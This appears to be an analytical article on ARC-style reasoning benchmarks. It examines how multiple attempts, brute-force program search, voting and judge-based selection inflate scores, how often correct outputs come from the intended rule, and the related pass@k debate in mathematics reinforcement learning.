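| Two fresh guesses from four outputs on each input | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| The same two of four candidate rules on every input | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the task with rows of three cells, the test inputs might be blue, red, red; yellow, green, green; and grey, orange, orange. A solver that submits both the most common colour and the leftmost colour gets all three right, and would do the same on any number of similar inputs. It would get credit even under a scoring rule that requires every test input to be right, although it does not have the rule.

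Another demonstration could eliminate one of the two rules before the solver submits anything, because demonstrations include their answers. Another test input wouldn't help, since its answer is hidden and the grading doesn't require the solver to commit to one rule.

ConceptARC gives every task three test inputs and allows a solver three guesses at each. Its main protection against shortcuts is that it has ten different tasks for each concept. Moskvichev and colleagues argue that a program is unlikely to find shortcuts for most of the ten. This is reasonable for accidental shortcuts, which vary from task to task, but less reassuring for a solver that systematically lists the rules that fit each new task and submits the best three.

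### Brute-force search in the 2020 contest

In 2019, Chollet thought ARC might be open to unintelligent shortcuts. He planned public contests partly because he expected competitors to find any such shortcuts quickly. Johan Sokrates Wind, competing as icecuber, won the first contest, held on Kaggle in 2020. His program used no machine learning and tried a vast number of combinations of simple operations.

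According to Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, Wind wrote 42 functions that each turn one grid into another, for example by cropping it or filling in the interior of objects. Some functions have variants, such as one for each colour that a function can erase, which brings the total to 142. Wind's program applies these to the task's inputs, then applies them again to the results, for up to four steps.

There are about 400 million ways to chain four of the 142 variants, but many chains produce the same grid, and the program stores each distinct result only once. It can still produce up to ten million candidate grids for each input. Because it transforms the demonstration inputs and the test input together, it already has a test output for any chain that reproduces the demonstrations. If no chain does so exactly, a fallback overlays partial results to match as many cells as possible. The program then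 ranks its solutions by a measure of complexity and submits the top three.

The program may still have found some intended rules exactly, because some are chains of cropping, flipping and recolouring that an exhaustive search can find. Much of the understanding in such cases was Wind's. Xu, Khalil and Sanner (2022), in *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, note that Wind first solved 200 ARC tasks by hand to develop the functions. *Formal Fields* (2020), a fellow contestant's account, adds that Wind tried to guess what ideas the hidden tasks would use.

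But a search this broad will also find rules that fit by accident. If one wrong candidate in a million reproduced all of a task's demonstrations, a search through ten million would find about ten of them. Ranking by simplicity helps, though Chollet warned in his 2019 paper against expecting the simplest program that fits the demonstrations to generalise well. With three predictions, the right program can rank third and still earn full credit.

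Xu and colleagues compared Wind's program with their own solver, ARGA, which represents a grid as objects and the relations between them. ARGA was slightly less accurate on most types of task, but it examined roughly a thousandth as many candidates before reaching a solution. They concluded that Wind's program "often overfits to the training instances", meaning that it finds rules that work on the demonstrations but fail on the test.

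The winning entry scored 20.6% on the hidden tasks, and the runner-up, another search program, scored 19%. According to Moskvichev and colleagues, a combination of the two reached about 31%. A later analysis of all entries found that 49% of the hidden tasks had been solved by at least one team, mostly with variations of brute-force program search. Chollet and colleagues, who report this in their ARC-AGI-2 paper, take it to mean that nearly half of the tasks might be vulnerable to exhaustive search.

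Chollet and colleagues write in their report on the 2024 contest that basic brute-force search could technically have scored 49% in 2020. This overstates what brute force could have done. The 49% pools the results of 914 teams, each with three predictions per test input, so it allows up to 2,742 predictions and counts a success if any one is right. If each team had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a task, the probability that at least one would solve it is 60%. Real entries were not independent, but the calculation shows that a pooled success is weak evidence about any single method. To score 49%, one entrant would have had to choose three of the pooled predictions for each test input, without the answer key, and include the correct one whenever it was there.

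*Formal Fields* points out that the teams could also submit to the contest three times a day for three months, so the 100 hidden tasks "were not really unseen" by the end. A team that used every submission would have made about 270. Teams could learn something from each score about which changes to their programs worked on those particular tasks.

Moskvichev and colleagues later ran the winning program on ConceptARC's 480 test inputs, again with three guesses each. It averaged about 51% across the concepts, compared with 91% for people, and its results varied widely, with 77% on "extend to boundary" but 23% on "copy". They attribute this unevenness to the program's lack of general concepts. It is equally plausible that Wind's functions covered some concepts better than others. Either way, success on one task was weak evidence of success on another. Wind didn't think the solution brought artificial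 general intelligence any closer.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, it removed from the evaluation sets every task that any entry in the 2020 contest had solved. Chollet and colleagues explain that such tasks might reward computing power over more general methods. Pooling the entries this way is sensible because it errs on the side of removing too many tasks. But ARC Prize kept the two-attempt rule, so a solver could still benefit from a short list of plausible outputs on the new tasks.

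Search also remained useful on those tasks. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for short rules. It scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using only 30 seconds of processor time per task. Its search is much less blind than Wind's because built-in pattern detectors guide it towards promising rules.

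The strongest recent entries use a language model to direct the search. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard in 2026. Several independent agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another component inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs. If two agents find different rules that both fit the demonstrations, the entry can submit the answer from each rule as a separate attempt.

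In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built an earlier system of this kind. It had GPT-4o write about 5,000 programs per task and then some 3,000 revisions of the best 12. A vote among the programs that fitted the demonstrations chose three outputs to submit, and the system solved about half of a sample of 100 public evaluation tasks. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, Melanie Mitchell, one of ConceptARC's authors, doubted that this involved any abstraction, arguing that a solver that is good at abstraction needs less search. It is reasonable to measure the amount of search, and ARC Prize has published the cost per task alongside scores since 2025. But a solver can find the intended rule through a wasteful search or make a quick, intuitive guess that is wrong, so the amount of search doesn't establish whether it ends up with the right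 rule.

### The case for keeping several hypotheses

A solver that considers several rules is often reasoning well, and scientists with limited data do much the same. When two rules fit the evidence equally well, a solver that commits to one is overconfident, and submitting both outputs is the best use of two attempts. Case and Danger title one of their sections "Only a fool plays with one hypothesis", and AlexNot returns a distribution of answers with an estimated probability for each.

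Getting the right rule into the top two is also an achievement. A solver has to halve a list of ten million candidates about 22 times to get down to two, and choosing between those two is only one more halving. By that measure, a hedger with the intended rule on its list has done nearly all the narrowing. It has done much more than a solver that guesses the colour of a single cell.

However, halving the number of candidates is harder at some stages than at others. A program like Wind's can eliminate most of its candidates mechanically, by checking whether they reproduce the demonstrations. Choosing among the rules that pass is harder. A person would reject a contrived rule in favour of the one a puzzle designer plausibly meant. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, notes that ARC-AGI-2 introduces "subtle distinctions between correct and plausible-but-wrong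 solutions" to resist brute-force enumeration. If the demonstrations contain enough information to make such a distinction, a solver that submits both outputs avoids a part of the task that was meant to be hard.

How much credit a hedger deserves therefore depends on whether the demonstrations favour one rule. If they support the competing rules equally well, no solver could do better, and full credit is fair. If they favour one, the hedger has made progress but has not finished the task. The difference would matter in the use Chollet had in mind for a human-level ARC solver, which was to let people program a computer by showing it a few examples. They would want one output for each new input, and would have no answer key to help them choose between two.

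## How often does a correct output come from the intended rule?

ARC-like benchmarks supply correct outputs but no written rules, and *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to check whether a solver has learned the intended logic. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three AI models to state a rule along with each output, then judged the rules by hand. For two of the models, about 27% of correct outputs came with a rule that the designers had not intended or that did not fit the demonstrations. Each model had one attempt per test input, so this figure does not include any effect of extra attempts.

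The title refers to the distinction in cognitive science between performance and competence. Performance is what a test-taker visibly does, such as the score it gets, and competence is the general ability that the test's designers want to measure. A student who has memorised past papers performs better than their competence warrants, and one who misreads the answer sheet performs worse.

### One output and one rule for each test input

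The study tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 test inputs of ConceptARC, a benchmark of simple tasks built around 16 concepts. For each test input, the model returned a rule in plain English and an output grid. It received the grids either as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, or as images. In some settings it could write and run Python code. The main comparison allowed Python and a medium amount of reasoning.

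The team took its human answers from unpublished data by Moskvichev and colleagues. Their participants saw the tasks as images and got 73% of the test inputs right on the first attempt.

Beger and colleagues sorted the rules into three classes. A "correct-intended" rule captures the designers' idea, a "correct-unintended" rule fits the demonstrations in some other way, and an "incorrect" rule does not fit them. One team member classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the whole team discussed the doubtful cases. As a check, four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules. Pairs of annotators agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that discounts chance agreement) of 0.70. This agreement is respectable but imperfect, so the percentages of rules in each class are approximate.

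A stated rule might also have little to do with how the model found its grid, so the team checked whether each grid followed from the rule given with it. With text input, and excluding missing or unclear answers, it did in 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. This makes it unlikely that the models wrote rules unrelated to their grids, but a model could still have found a grid in one way and then written down a different rule that produces the same grid.

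### The rules behind the correct outputs

In this table, the models had text input, medium effort and Python. The last four columns are shares of each solver's correct outputs.

| Solver | Outputs correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
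| People (image input) | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct outputs from o3 and Gemini came from unintended or incorrect rules, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. In the hypothetical example with Bayes' theorem, a single-attempt success reflected the rule 80% of the time. Claude's correct outputs reflected the intended rule about as often, and those from o3 and Gemini did so less often.

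If a success required the intended rule as well as a correct output, o3 would have 264 successes out of 480 instead of 363. Gemini would drop from 290 to 210 and Claude from 264 to 212, so Gemini would lose its lead of about five percentage points over Claude.

The human figure is the least certain. For almost a fifth of their correct outputs, people gave no rule, or one too unclear to classify. Leaving these outputs out raises the human figure from 7% to about 9%. Counting them all as cases of a bad rule would raise it to 26%, which is close to the figure for o3 and Gemini and above Claude's. It is very unlikely that all of them came from bad rules, but the gap between people and models could be smaller than it looks. People also saw colours where the models saw digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts.

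In one ConceptARC task, the input is a row of coloured cells and the intended rule is to return the middle colour. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fitted all the demonstrations and gave the right cell for the test input, so the answer received full credit. Gemini gave a very similar rule and was also right, while o3 returned the middle element. In an invented row with colours written as the digits 2, 5, 8, each value occurs once and the second smallest, 5, is also in the middle. In the row 5, 2, 8, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still returns 5.

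Other shortcuts matter more when a solver has several attempts or a task has several test inputs. In a task about horizontal and vertical shapes, the demonstrations left only two plausible outputs, a cyan line along the top or one down the right-hand side. o3's stated rule ignored the shapes' orientation, and Beger and colleagues estimate that such a rule would be right about half the time. A solver with two attempts could submit both lines and be certain of success. In another task, the goal was to find the shape at the bottom of a stack. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, which would have given the right output on all three test inputs.

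The team also classified the rules behind wrong outputs, so we can calculate how often each kind of rule gave the right output. For o3, intended rules did so in 264 of 275 cases (96%) and unintended rules in 76 of 137 (55%). Across the three models, unintended rules gave the right output in 158 of 312 cases, or about half. A solver whose unintended rule works on half of all inputs, as in the earlier table of imaginary solvers, is therefore realistic.

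Only 11 of o3's 117 wrong outputs came with the intended rule, so o3 rarely failed by misapplying a rule it had correctly understood. A second attempt would therefore help mainly by letting it try another rule.

### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

Beger and colleagues say that they don't regard unintended rules as incorrect. A pattern in the digits is part of the model's input, so a model that finds one has solved the problem as posed. The objection is to treating the score as evidence of human-like abstraction. Colour codes are arbitrary, so a rule that depends on them stops working when someone numbers the colours differently.

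The team ran a similar test on ARC itself with a later model, GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@". This leaves every puzzle's logic intact. Over two runs on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, accuracy fell from 77.2% and 80.8% with digits to 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to about 15%. The team suggests that the model has overfitted to the usual digits and may be using numerical shortcuts. The model may also just be worse at reading grids of punctuation, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

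ConceptARC may be unusually open to shortcuts, since its tasks are deliberately simple, and all three models in the main study date from 2025. *PotARCin*, a follow-up, tests newer models on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. There, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked five models to use each task's rule in five further ways:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether new input-output pairs follow it
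- invent a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work back from an output to a possible input

The models produced the correct output on 63% to 89% of tasks but passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58%. The gap ranged from 25 to 52 percentage points across models.

Part of that gap exists because passing five tests is harder than passing one. But when models that had written a correct program for a task got another test on the same task wrong, the wrong answer agreed with their own program only 21% of the time. A model can therefore state the intended rule correctly and then fail to follow it in another answer, which makes it harder to say that the model simply "has" the rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) also studies conceptual understanding in reasoning models.

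### Right rules with wrong grids

With image input, the models' accuracy fell sharply, and it understated rather than overstated how often they found the intended rule. o3 stated the intended rule on 40.0% of test inputs but produced the correct grid on only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%, and for Claude 14.4% and 6.9%. Many of the failures were perceptual, such as misjudging the size of a grid, putting an object slightly out of place or matching a colour to the wrong digit. Beger and colleagues found visual errors of this kind in about half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's.

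When o3 worked from images, 28% of its wrong grids came with the intended rule, compared with 9% when it worked from text. Scores on images therefore understate competence, and the original case for extra attempts, that they forgive mechanical errors, is stronger there. A second attempt would give o3 another chance to apply a rule it had already found.

### From one attempt to several

None of these figures measures how much credit a second attempt would add for solvers that haven't found the intended rule. Measuring that would require classifying the rule used in each attempt, including attempts made after a failure.

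The team ran each model three times on 48 of the test inputs, with text input and no Python. Overall accuracy and the mix of rules were stable across runs, but individual answers were not. Each model's rule fell into the same class in all three runs on only about 55% of the inputs. o3 was right in all three runs or wrong in all three on 39 of the 48 inputs, Gemini on 35 and Claude on 25.

These counts are enough to estimate the gain from a second attempt. If one of three runs is right, Chen and colleagues' formula for repeated samples gives a pass@1 of one third and a pass@2 of two thirds. If two are right, the figures are two thirds and one. Either way, the gain is one third for each input with mixed results. Overall, the gain is about 6 points for o3, 9 for Gemini and 16 for Claude, all more than the 1.5 to 5.4 points for the small networks on ARC-AGI-1. Much of Claude's gain may come from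 formatting. In the main run without Python, its accuracy would have been 72.5% instead of 60.2% if the graders had accepted correct grids in the wrong format.

A second run often produces a different rule, and sometimes a better one. In each of its four main text settings, o3 stated the intended rule on 48% to 57% of the test inputs. When Beger and colleagues pooled its text answers, at least one answer contained the intended rule on 86% of the inputs. Some of the successes gained from extra attempts would therefore come from finding the intended rule on a later attempt. The team has published its data, so someone could count how many of the successes with two or three attempts on the 48 inputs involved the intended rule.

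There is less evidence from ARC itself. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) presents a solver that treats the puzzles as images, and shows one ambiguous task on which its two guesses followed different rules. One rule turns a red box blue only if an extended blue line goes through it, while the other turns it blue if the line just touches it. Both rules are plausible, and a second attempt is meant to cover this kind of ambiguity.

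The best available clue to how common this is comes from *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), which studied the wrong answers of more than 1,700 people on the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Participants had up to three attempts per task and learned after each whether it was correct. For each wrong grid, a language model proposed small edits to a program for the intended rule, and the researchers kept any edited program that reproduced the grid exactly. After setting aside wrong attempts that looked like procedural slips, they found such a program for 49% of the rest.

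Of the wrong attempts that LeGris and colleagues could model, only 1.7% followed a rule that fitted every demonstration. Another 21% followed a rule that fitted some of them, and the rest followed rules that fitted none. This suggests that people seldom fail an ARC task by choosing the wrong one of two equally valid rules, which weakens ambiguity as a reason for giving everyone a second attempt. The 1.7% figure is probably too low, because the method covers only rules close to the intended one and would miss valid rules of a very different kind. That may also be why it is so far below the figure for o3, which gave an unintended rule that fitted all the demonstrations with 52% of its wrong ConceptARC outputs. Because the study modelled only wrong answers, its results can't show how many right answers were lucky.

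### Hundreds of attempts in mathematics

Researchers who test language models on mathematics have argued over the related question of whether a high pass@k shows that a model can reason its way to the answer. Their argument concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts many problems and a program rewards it for each correct final answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem.

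The trained models did better with one attempt but worse with many. On 821 olympiad-level problems, 450 steps of training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at reaching solutions it could already find but narrows the range of problems it can solve. This conclusion assumes that one success in hundreds of samples is evidence that a model can solve a problem.

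A model allowed many attempts might reach a correct answer by guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the tests Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 0.2% chance of success with two attempts but a 64% chance with 1,024. For the 2024 AIME, they removed problems that the untrained model occasionally got right without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. They then read each model's solutions to the problems it had solved with a success rate below 5%. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. The pattern also held for programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

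This check shows that the untrained model could sometimes reason correctly, but not how many of its correct answers came from sound reasoning. One sound solution was enough to pass, even if many flawed ones reached the same answer.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning before an answer. The measure uses the standard pass@k formula but counts a sample as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. If a model produces eight solutions, four with the right answer but only one of those with sound reasoning, its pass@2 is 79% and its CoT-Pass@2 is 25%.

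Reading so many solutions by hand was impractical, so Wen and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter language model judge each one three times. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with the same model after RLVR. The base model's pass@k caught up with the trained model's as $k$ grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model's CoT-Pass@K stayed clearly higher on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, up to 1,024 attempts. One of the base model's solutions relied on the false claim that a rhombus must be a square and still reached the correct answer, 480.

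The result is less general than the paper's title suggests. The trained model had little or no advantage on two other mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AMC23, and none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. The judge's instructions also counted missing steps as a flaw, so it may have favoured the trained model partly for writing out its work more fully. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's decisions by hand and found them reliable, but acknowledge that it makes mistakes.

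Later papers disagree on the matter. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) sides with the critics of pass@k, arguing that at large $k$ a model may eventually get every numerical problem right by guessing, and proposes a measure that accounts for reliability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats the loss at large $k$ as real and traces it to borderline problems, where training can make a model settle on a common wrong approach before it has sampled the rare correct one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title.

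There is also evidence against Wen and colleagues' broader claim that rewarding correct answers encourages correct reasoning. They prove this for a simplified version of the training, assuming that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that RLVR does not generally make a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning, or make it easier for an outside checker to recover the answer from that reasoning. On many of the tasks, the models could find the answer without writing any reasoning.

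## How do solvers choose the outputs they submit?

In the mathematics studies, researchers checked as many as 1,024 samples against the answer key to find a correct one. An ARC solver may generate more samples than that, but it must choose two outputs to submit before any are graded. Readers can therefore infer little from the number of attempts about how much the solver searched beforehand.

### One test input and a hundred samples

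Suppose a solver generates 100 samples for a test input. Grid A comes up 34 times, grid B 22 times and grid C 15 times. The other 29 samples each give a different grid. Grid B is correct, but the solver doesn't have access to the correct answer.

Coverage is the share of test inputs for which at least one sample is correct. This input counts towards coverage because B is among the samples, and it would still count if B had come up only once.

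In solver selection, the solver chooses which of its samples to submit, without access to the answer key. If this solver submits its two most common grids, it picks A and B.

The final selection uses the answer key. The grader compares the submitted outputs, A and B, with the key, finds that B matches, and gives full credit, even though the solver ranked A first.

| What the solver submits | Chance of success on this input |
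|---|---|
| One sample picked at random | 22% |
| Two samples picked at random | 39% |
| The most common grid | 0% |
| The two most common grids | 100% |
| All 100 samples (coverage) | 100% |

If C were the correct grid, the input would still count towards coverage, but the solver would have discarded the right answer. No selection method could help if the correct grid were not in the pool. Real solvers fail in both ways. On about a fifth of the tasks in Wang and Reid's test, TRM produced the correct grid but did not rank it in the top two.

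### Running candidates on the demonstrations

When the samples are programs, a solver can run each one on the demonstration inputs and discard those that give the wrong outputs. Suppose the 100 samples above came from programs, and 30 of the programs reproduce every demonstration output. Among these, 18 produce grid B for the test input, nine produce A and three produce C. Discarding the other 70 moves B into first place, so one attempt is now enough.

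Greenblatt's 2024 system worked this way with thousands of programs per task. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Berman's entry from the same year generated up to 500 Python functions per task and scored 53.6%, while the same language model scored 14% when asked directly.

*How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (Berman, 2025) describes the next version, which used plain English instructions as candidates because the rules of ARC-AGI-2 tasks are often awkward to write in Python. xAI's Grok-4 writes 30 candidate instructions for a task. Further calls to Grok-4 apply each instruction to the demonstration inputs, and the system scores the results, with partial credit for correct cells. If no instruction is perfect, the system shows Grok-4 where the outputs of the best five went wrong and has it revise each one. If that fails too, the system gives Grok-4 the five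 best instructions together and has it write five new ones. The system generates at most 40 candidates per task. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, at $8.42 per task, and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

Checking an English instruction is less reliable than running a program, which always gives the same output for the same input. A model may follow an instruction correctly on one call and apply it incorrectly on the next, so a good instruction can fail the check. A vague instruction can also pass because the model fills in the missing details correctly.

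Many wrong rules pass even a reliable check. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash write 16 programs for each of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, and repeated this three times.

| Stage | Tasks out of 120 |
|---|---|
| At least one program reproduces every demonstration | 102–106 |
| At least one such program is also right on the test | 71–72 |
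| The solver submits a correct answer | 61–64 |

On about a quarter of the tasks, every program that passed the check was wrong. Another eight to eleven tasks were selection failures, where the pool contained a correct program but the solver submitted something else. Overall, the solver solved only about 60% of the tasks for which it had a program that fitted the demonstrations, even with two attempts. On ARC-AGI-1, DreamCoder's programs that fitted the demonstrations failed much less often, but it found such programs for only a small share of the tasks, probably the simplest ones.

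Checking programs against the demonstrations rarely throws away a correct answer. In each configuration that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues examined, at most two programs gave the right test output without reproducing the demonstrations. Fitting the demonstrations is therefore nearly necessary for success on these tasks, but far from sufficient.

They also trained a classifier to predict which fitting programs would be right. It gained 4.4 tasks when choosing among independently written programs but none when the candidates were close variants of one another, presumably because the variants were too similar to tell apart.

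### Voting

A solver that produces grids directly has no program to run, but it can count how often it produces each grid and submit the most common ones. With enough samples, one attempt succeeds whenever the correct grid is the most common, however small its share. Two attempts also succeed when the correct grid is the second most common.

Like TRM, many solvers collect their votes from rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of the task. A solver that draws 1,000 samples from the original version might repeat the same misreading hundreds of times, but a mistake that depends on the orientation or the colours is less likely to recur in the other versions. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee also gave GPT-4 rotated puzzles, but they graded its answers directly, without first taking a vote to find the most common one.

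Two small networks, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and its simpler successor TRM, improve their results by running on about 1,000 altered versions of each task and choosing outputs by vote. HRM, from the Singapore lab Sapient, has 27 million parameters and attracted wide attention in mid-2025 for scoring 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) compares TRM with and without the vote. A single pass over the unaltered puzzle solved 29.25% of the public evaluation tasks, and voting solved 40.00%. Both figures allow one answer per puzzle, so the whole gain of 10.75 points comes from choosing among hidden samples before submitting one. In Wang and Reid's test of TRM, a second attempt added 3.1 points, less than a third of the gain from voting.

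In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* seemed to reach the opposite conclusion about HRM. It found that altering the tasks mattered a great deal in training but that the size of the voting pool had limited impact. HRM came close to its best score with 300 versions instead of 1,000, and within 4% of it with only 30.

These results are compatible because most of the gain from voting comes from the first few dozen votes. Suppose the correct grid makes up 30% of the samples and the most common wrong one 15%. A single sample is right 30% of the time. With 30 votes, the correct grid gets more votes than that wrong one about nine times in ten, and with 300 it almost always does. ARC Prize compared large pools with smaller ones, whereas Roye-Azar and colleagues compared a large pool with no vote at all.

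Voting can also beat checked programs. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues sampled 12 grids per test input from the same Gemini model and submitted the two most common. This solved 93 of the 120 tasks, while their best program-writing solver solved 68. The comparison somewhat favours the vote, which used more model calls. The programs also had to use a fixed vocabulary of functions, and unrestricted Python did better. But 14 program-writing set-ups together solved only 81 tasks.

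An unchecked grid that the model writes directly is more reliable than a program that reproduces all the demonstrations. This may be because the model can check a rule against the demonstrations in its reasoning before it writes the grid. It may also be able to apply a rule that it can't easily write as code. Of the 28 tasks that only the grid-writing solver got right, 27 had at least one program that reproduced all the demonstrations but failed on the test input.

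### Probabilities and judges

The correct answer gets fewer votes when the grid is large. If a language model gets each cell right with probability 0.99, independently, it will produce a perfect 3 by 3 grid 91% of the time but a perfect 20 by 20 grid only 1.8% of the time. Fifty samples of the larger grid would probably contain at most two copies of the correct answer, which is hardly enough to win a vote.

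A language model writes a grid piece by piece and assigns a probability to each piece. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole grid, which a solver can use to rank candidates that came up only once. The ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest, combined a fine-tuned model with depth-first search, which extends one partial grid at a time and turns back when the probability falls too low. This finds likely grids without relying on random sampling.

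The team's 2025 entry, which came second with 16.53% on ARC-AGI-2, used what Chollet and colleagues call "perspective-based scoring". The general idea is to score each candidate by the probability the model gives it across rotated or recoloured versions of the puzzle. Suppose the model gives one grid a probability of 0.5 in the original puzzle but 0.02 in a rotated version, and gives another grid 0.3 in both. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.01 for the first grid and 0.09 for the second, so the second ranks higher. A vote, by contrast, would count only the versions in which the model produced each grid.

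Votes and probabilities favour the answer a model tends to give, which is often wrong on hard tasks. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, therefore tried to select correct answers that appear in only a minority of samples. Land's solver asks several commercial models for up to 29 answers per task, some from text, some from images and some with the help of code. In three further calls, models act as judges, each reading all the answers with their reasoning and naming a first and second choice. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the solver submits the two different grids with the most points. If the judges choose A then B, A then C, and B then A, the totals are five for A, three for B and one for C, so the solver submits A and B.

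On the public tasks, using the judges to select answers solved seven more test instances than a majority vote over the same answers, and the judges accounted for 13% of the total cost. On the hidden tasks, the solver scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task, compared with 54.2% for the best single model at the time. That gain of almost 19 points comes from several models, more samples and better selection, and the judges alone can't account for most of it.

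Land's judges may also combine several answers into a new grid. Coverage is then no longer an upper limit, because the solver can submit an output that was not in the pool. On one task about spaceship-like shapes, though, all 29 answers were wrong, so the judges had no correct answer to choose.

### Filling the second slot

The simplest second attempt is the output that ranks second by votes, probability or points. If the solver's estimates are accurate, no other choice can do better, because the two most likely outputs have the highest combined chance of success.

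However, the output with the second-most votes may differ from the top one in a single cell, in which case both probably come from the same rule, with a slip in one of them. Submitting both makes sense if a slip is the main risk. If the rule is wrong, both will fail, and the second slot would have been better used on a less popular output from another rule. Vote counts can hide this risk because hundreds of votes may share one misreading. A solver can correct for unreliable vote counts by submitting a deliberately different second answer.

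Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' solver ranks programs by how many demonstrations they reproduce and submits the output of the top one. For the second attempt, it uses the next program in the ranking whose test output is different. The two programs may still share the same idea, since a bug can make programs meant to apply the same rule produce different outputs.

Their experiment also gives a fairly direct estimate of how much the second attempt adds. A solver can save money by generating programs one at a time and stopping early. When it stopped at the first program that fitted the demonstrations, it solved 56.0 of 120 tasks. When it continued until it had two fitting programs with different test outputs, or had used all 16 samples, it solved 66.3. Programs that don't fit are almost never right, so nearly all of the difference must come from tasks where the first fitting program was wrong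 and a later one was right. The second attempt therefore added about ten solved tasks, or 15% of the 66.3. That raised the score by 8.6 percentage points, more than the second attempt added for any of the small networks on ARC-AGI-1.

Developers disagree about how to get diverse candidates. Land found that repeatedly refining an answer made the candidates more alike and lowered the score, and so preferred independent samples. Berman's systems depend on refinement, although the 2025 version starts with 30 independent instructions and revises them only if none fits. *ARCANA* (2026) describes a system with 48 million parameters, built to the 2026 contest's hardware limits, that is also designed to produce varied candidates before submitting two. It reports a score of 32.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

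### What the samples cost

The systems below differ in their test sets as well as their methods, so the scores are not a ranking.

| System | Samples per task | How it selects | Attempts | Score | Cost per task, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | about 8,000 programs | demonstrations, then a vote | 3 | about 50%, ARC-AGI-1 public | |
| Berman, 2024 | up to 500 programs | demonstrations | 2 | 53.6%, ARC-AGI-1 hidden | |
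| Berman, 2025 | up to 40 instructions | demonstrations | 2 | 79.6%, ARC-AGI-1 | $8.42 |
| HRM, 2025 | about 1,000 grids | vote | 2 | 32%, ARC-AGI-1 hidden | $1.48 |
| Land, 2026 | up to 29 grids | judges | 2 | 72.9%, ARC-AGI-2 hidden | $38.99 |

The cost of a sample varies widely. HRM's thousand grids cost about a seventh of a cent each, including training the network, while Land's 29 answers cost at least $1.34 each. Sample counts have also fallen as models have improved. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a system by Pang that reached 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 for an estimated $2.56 per task. Pang's system evolves Python programs and builds a library of reusable parts.

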